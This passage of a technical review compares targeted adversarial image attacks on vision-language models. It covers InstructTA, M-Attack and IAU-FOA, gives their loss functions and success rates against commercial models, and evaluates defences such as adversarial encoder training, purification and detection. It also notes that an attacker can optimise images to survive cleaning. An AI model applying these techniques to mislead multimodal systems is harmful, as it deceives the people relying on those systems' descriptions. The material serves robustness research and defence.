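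A limited search of preprints found no independent test that uses InstructTA as a baseline. *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which introduces a newer targeted attack, would have been well suited to such a test because its victim models include InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 and it evaluates results with both CLIP scores and GPT-4. Its baselines include MF-it, MF-ii and M-Attack but not InstructTA, perhaps because it assumes an attacker who does not know the victim's encoder. Wang and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could repeat the tests and run the missing comparison with unrelated instructions.

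## Later attacks on unknown models, and defences

Some attacks target exact words rather than a meaning. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey and colleagues used gradients from the whole vision-language model, including its language model, to compute images that make it output a string the attacker chooses. CroPA has a similar goal. InstructTA requires less access to the model, and any wording with the target meaning counts as a success, so its success rates are not comparable with theirs.

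### Attacks without the victim's encoder

InstructTA cannot be used as designed on most commercial systems, because their makers do not disclose the vision encoder. Three attacks from 2024 and 2025 do not require this knowledge. In each, the attacker uses public CLIP encoders to compute the adversarial image and never queries the victim model.

*Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presented AdvDiffVLM, which alters the photograph with a diffusion model, a generator that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. The attacker adds some noise to the photograph and has the generator remove it, nudging each step towards the features that four CLIP encoders extract from a target picture. The result contains traces of plausible image content instead of fine noise, and the method sets no fixed limit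 on how much a pixel may change.

On photographs from a 2017 NeurIPS competition, with COCO captions as target texts, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 66.7% of images for BLIP-2 and 58.6% for MiniGPT-4. On 100 images, it succeeded on 37% for GPT-4V and 17% for Gemini. Its BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 rates are higher than InstructTA's 51.9% and 16.4%, even though its attacker knows less. However, its test is easier, because Guo and colleagues count a success whenever the answer includes the target's main object. In one of their examples, the target is a smiling man with two plates of food, and they present LLaVA's description of a plate of vegetables and meat as a success, although it mentions no man.

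In *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, the attacker combines the CLIP vectors of the altered image and its caption. A captioning model describes the image again after every step, so the caption changes gradually, in one example from a bird in a park to two boys playing baseball. The loss pulls the combined vector towards the target's and pushes it away from the original's.

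The test uses the same datasets, budget and kind of question as AttackVLM's. A language model such as GPT-4 gives each answer 1 point if it matches the target, half a point if it matches neither the target nor the original, and otherwise 0. Xie and colleagues define the targeted success rate as the average score. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 it is 14.5%, compared with 3.0% for MF-it, but the half points make up most of it. Let T be this average, F the share of answers that earned any points, a the share of full successes and b the share of half-point answers. Then

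$$T = a + \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad F = a + b, \qquad \text{so} \quad a = 2T - F$$

With F at 28.4%, full successes come to about 0.6%, compared with 0.4% for MF-it. Nearly all of the improvement on LLaVA therefore comes from answers that were wrong but not what the attacker wanted. This assumes that Xie and colleagues applied their formula as written, which their main results support, since T is never below half of F. On UniDiffuser, the same calculation gives 89.5% for Chain of Attack and 81.6% for MF-ii, a substantial gain in full successes.

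Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, began by examining failed attacks. The perturbations looked like evenly spread noise, and about a fifth of the victims' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". At each step of their method, M-Attack, the attacker crops a random part of the altered image (between half and all of it), enlarges the crop and matches it to the target image in three CLIP encoders. This puts recognisable details of the target into many parts of the picture. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims, which is the same overfitting that Zhao and colleagues suspected in MF-it.

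With a budget of 16 and 100 of the competition photographs, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images for GPT-4o, 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AttackVLM's image matching reached at most 2% on any model. The victim model captions both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counts as a success, although the rating instructions reserve 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions that share only a general theme. On 1,000 images, the success rate for GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 39.9% at 0.7.

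Reducing the perturbation budget from 16 to 8 lowered M-Attack's success from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o, but from 29% to 5% on Claude. If Wang and colleagues ran M-Attack with their usual budget of 8, the smaller budget may partly explain its poor result on BLIP-2 in their test.

### Results on recent commercial models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, take the matching of local details further. Their attack, IAU-FOA, uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, a small vision-language model called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Each surrogate produces an overall vector for the image and one vector for each patch. The attacker groups the patch vectors of each image into ten clusters and minimises, for every surrogate,

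$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\big(z(x'), z(x_t)\big) + 2\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij})$$

Here z is the overall vector, and S_ij is the similarity between cluster i of the adversarial image and cluster j of the target image. The weights P_ij come from optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing up two sets with the least total mismatch. The weights are larger for pairs that are already similar, and the pairing is looser for clusters with no good counterpart. At each step the attacker averages the gradient over five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation depends less on how one encoder handles brightness and colour.

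In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on five commercial models at a budget of 16, with 1,000 competition photographs and 1,000 COCO images as targets. Each model described both images in at most 25 words, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the descriptions. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a success. The table compares IAU-FOA with M-Attack-v2, a refinement of M-Attack, and MPCAttack, which combines features from several kinds of vision model.

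| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The average is 21.5 percentage points above MPCAttack's, and most of the gain comes from the three GPT models. These five models are a fairer test than the six older commercial models in the paper's main comparison, because Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings based on its success against those six.

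The main comparison is still useful because the same judge scored all the earlier attacks. On the six older models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Chain of Attack succeeded on 0.1% of images on average, AdvDiffVLM on 15.9%, M-Attack on 34.8% and IAU-FOA on 75.0%. All except AdvDiffVLM used the same surrogates and budget. On the open model LLaVA-1.6, Chain of Attack succeeded on only 0.4% of images, close to the rate of full successes calculated above for LLaVA-1.5. Chain of Attack's near-zero results suggest that this judge rarely mistakes a failed attack for a success.

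Newer models are not reliably harder to attack. At the threshold of 0.5, M-Attack succeeded on 5.5% of images against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Li and colleagues' test, and on 53.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 in this test. The two extra surrogate models may explain some of the difference.

None of these rates can be set directly beside InstructTA's, because the tests differ in several ways at once.

| Attack | Surrogates | Budget | Photographs | What counts as a success |
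|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructTA | Victim's encoder and InstructBLIP's Q-Former | 8 | ImageNet | GPT-4 says the answer describes the same things as the target text |
| AdvDiffVLM | Four CLIP encoders | No pixel limit | 2017 competition | The answer includes the target's main object |
| Chain of Attack | One CLIP encoder | 8 | ImageNet | Average score from a language model, with half points for other wrong answers |
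| M-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | 16 | 2017 competition | Caption similarity above 0.3, rated by a language model |
| IAU-FOA | Three CLIP encoders and two other models | 16 | 2017 competition | Caption similarity of at least 0.5, rated by GPT-4o |

The budget alone affects the results, since InstructTA does better on BLIP-2 with a budget of 16 than with 8. The choice of question probably matters more. A 25-word description has room for little beyond the main subject, whereas InstructTA's target texts answer 11 different, if similar, instructions. The main results for all four later attacks come from general requests to describe the picture. They show that an attack can succeed without the victim's encoder, but not that the model would still answer according to the false scene if asked a narrow question.

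### Research on shared encoders

Researchers still study attacks in which the attacker knows the encoder. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, argue that many vision-language models share a standard encoder, and that attacks on fully unknown models are inefficient. Their attack is untargeted and pushes the image's features towards a general prototype unlike the original. It concentrates on the patches that receive the most attention in the encoder, and updates that choice as the image changes. It reduced the attacked models' scores by 75.1% on average across several tasks and models. This figure measures damage to correct answers, not how often an attacker could obtain a chosen answer.

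Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, list InstructTA among the attacks that assume a shared or very similar encoder, and investigate why such attacks transfer poorly. They mapped which image patches matter most to different models, took the top 20% from each map, and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. For two CLIP encoders compared with SigLIP, another image-text encoder, the overlap was 0.156 and 0.095. Two sets chosen at random would on average share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, which gives

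$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.11$$

The encoders therefore agree little more than chance would predict. A perturbation concentrated on the patches that matter to one encoder may miss those that matter to another.

This explanation is limited, because the overlap between LLaVA-1.5 and its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, was also only 0.112. The language model may rely on different patches from those that dominate the encoder's overall vector. This may be one reason why MF-it, which matches only that vector, does so badly on LLaVA even with the right encoder.

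Maps based on a caption of the image matched LLaVA better, with an overlap of 0.223. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use such maps to direct their untargeted attack at the objects in the caption. On 1,000 captioned photographs from Flickr30k, the attack changed the description for 55.4% of images on LLaVA and 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, as judged by a language model. The best earlier attack reached 46.0% and 31.4%. The budget of 8 is an average over the picture, so pixels on the main objects can change by more than 8. This gives the method some advantage over attacks that limit every pixel to 8.

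### Training a more robust encoder

Wang and colleagues propose two defences against InstructTA but test neither. One is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial images so that it learns to answer correctly despite them. The other is to detect altered images by looking for discrepancies in their instruction-aware features.

Others have measured the effect of adversarial training on similar models. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, retrain only the vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, using ImageNet photographs without labels. They borrow preference optimisation, a technique that developers use to make language models favour some answers over others. The model describes each photograph twice, once from the clean image x and once from an untargeted adversarial version x′. The clean description y_w is the preferred answer, and the misled one y_l is the rejected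 answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x')}\right)$$

π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the same for the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the clean description becomes more likely than it was originally and the misled one less likely. A second term, −log π(y_w | x′), trains the model to give the clean description for the adversarial image as well. To save computation, Liu and colleagues train the encoder with a language model of only 450 million parameters and then move it into larger models, including LLaVA-1.5.

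AdPO tested its defence with an exact-string attack that had full access to the defended model. The attack had 10,000 steps and a budget of 4, and was tried on 20 images for each of five target strings. All 100 attempts succeeded on the original LLaVA-1.5 and none succeeded with AdPO's encoder. No successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Encoders trained with three earlier methods, TeCoA, TGA and FARE, at a budget of 4 also allowed no successes, so this test does not distinguish AdPO from them.

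The methods differ more in how much they lower scores on ordinary images. The table gives scores for LLaVA-1.5 on clean images and, after the slash, under an untargeted attack with a budget of 4. The number after each method's name is its training budget. COCO scores measure how closely captions match those written by people. The other two columns give accuracy on questions about images, which in TextVQA involve reading text in the picture.

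| Encoder | COCO captions | VQA v2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 9.3 |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 10.9 |
| AdPO, 2 | 114.3 / 40.7 | 71.9 / 23.1 | 32.2 / 10.2 |
| AdPO, 4 | 109.2 / 47.8 | 70.0 / 32.4 | 30.0 / 10.1 |

AdPO loses less ordinary accuracy than the older methods at the same training budget, but it still loses about a fifth on TextVQA. The encoder is much harder to mislead than before, but an untargeted attack still more than halves accuracy on VQA v2.

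It is uncertain whether this would stop InstructTA. The test gave the attacker more knowledge than InstructTA's attacker has, which makes it stronger evidence for the defence, but it used half of InstructTA's budget and counted an attack as successful only if the model produced an exact string. A defended model might avoid that string and still describe the attacker's scene in other words, which InstructTA's judge would count as a success. A retrained encoder might also help because it differs from the published one, since InstructTA depends heavily on having the right encoder. That benefit would shrink if the developer published the new encoder too, or if the new encoder remained close enough to the old one for perturbations to transfer.

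### Cleaning and detecting altered images

A service can also process images before passing them to the model, without retraining it. Jia and colleagues applied six such methods to attacks on the six older commercial models, with 100 image pairs for each. Without this processing, IAU-FOA succeeded on 85.5% of this smaller set. JPEG compression reduced its success rate only to 80.3%. The most effective method was DISCO, a trained network that reconstructs the image, which reduced the rate to 58.7%. DISCO reduced MPCAttack's success rate further, from 69.0% to 38.2%.

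Purification with a diffusion model did better in Guo and colleagues' tests. The method, DiffPure, adds noise to drown out the perturbation and then removes the noise. It lowered AdvDiffVLM's success rate from 66.7% to 10.2% on BLIP-2 and from 91.2% to 18.0% on LLaVA-1.5. After purification, the best conventional attack succeeded no more than 6% of the time on any victim model. AdvDiffVLM's changes probably survive better because a diffusion model produced them. Liu and colleagues point out that purification also alters ordinary images and can make the vision-language model's answers worse.

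In these tests, the attacker computed the images without accounting for the cleaning. An attacker who expects cleaning can optimise the image to survive it, much as IAU-FOA does for changes in brightness and colour. The measured reductions are therefore the best case for the defender.

Detection has a similar weakness. The discrepancies Wang and colleagues refer to might arise because InstructTA's loss makes an image's features vary less between paraphrases of a single question. But an ordinary image's features probably vary little between those paraphrases too. Many victim models do not compute instruction-aware features, so a service that runs them would need a separate Q-Former for the check.

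*MirrorCheck* (2024), by Fares and colleagues, describes a detector that uses a text-to-image generator to draw what the model's answer describes, then flags the input image if the features of the two pictures differ too much. This suits targeted attacks, in which the answer describes a scene that the photograph does not contain. The choice of encoder for the comparison is critical, however, because InstructTA brings the altered image close to the target in the features of the victim's own encoder. A detector that used the same encoder could find the two pictures similar and let the image through. A different encoder should work better against InstructTA, but less well against attacks such as IAU-FOA, which match the target in several encoders.
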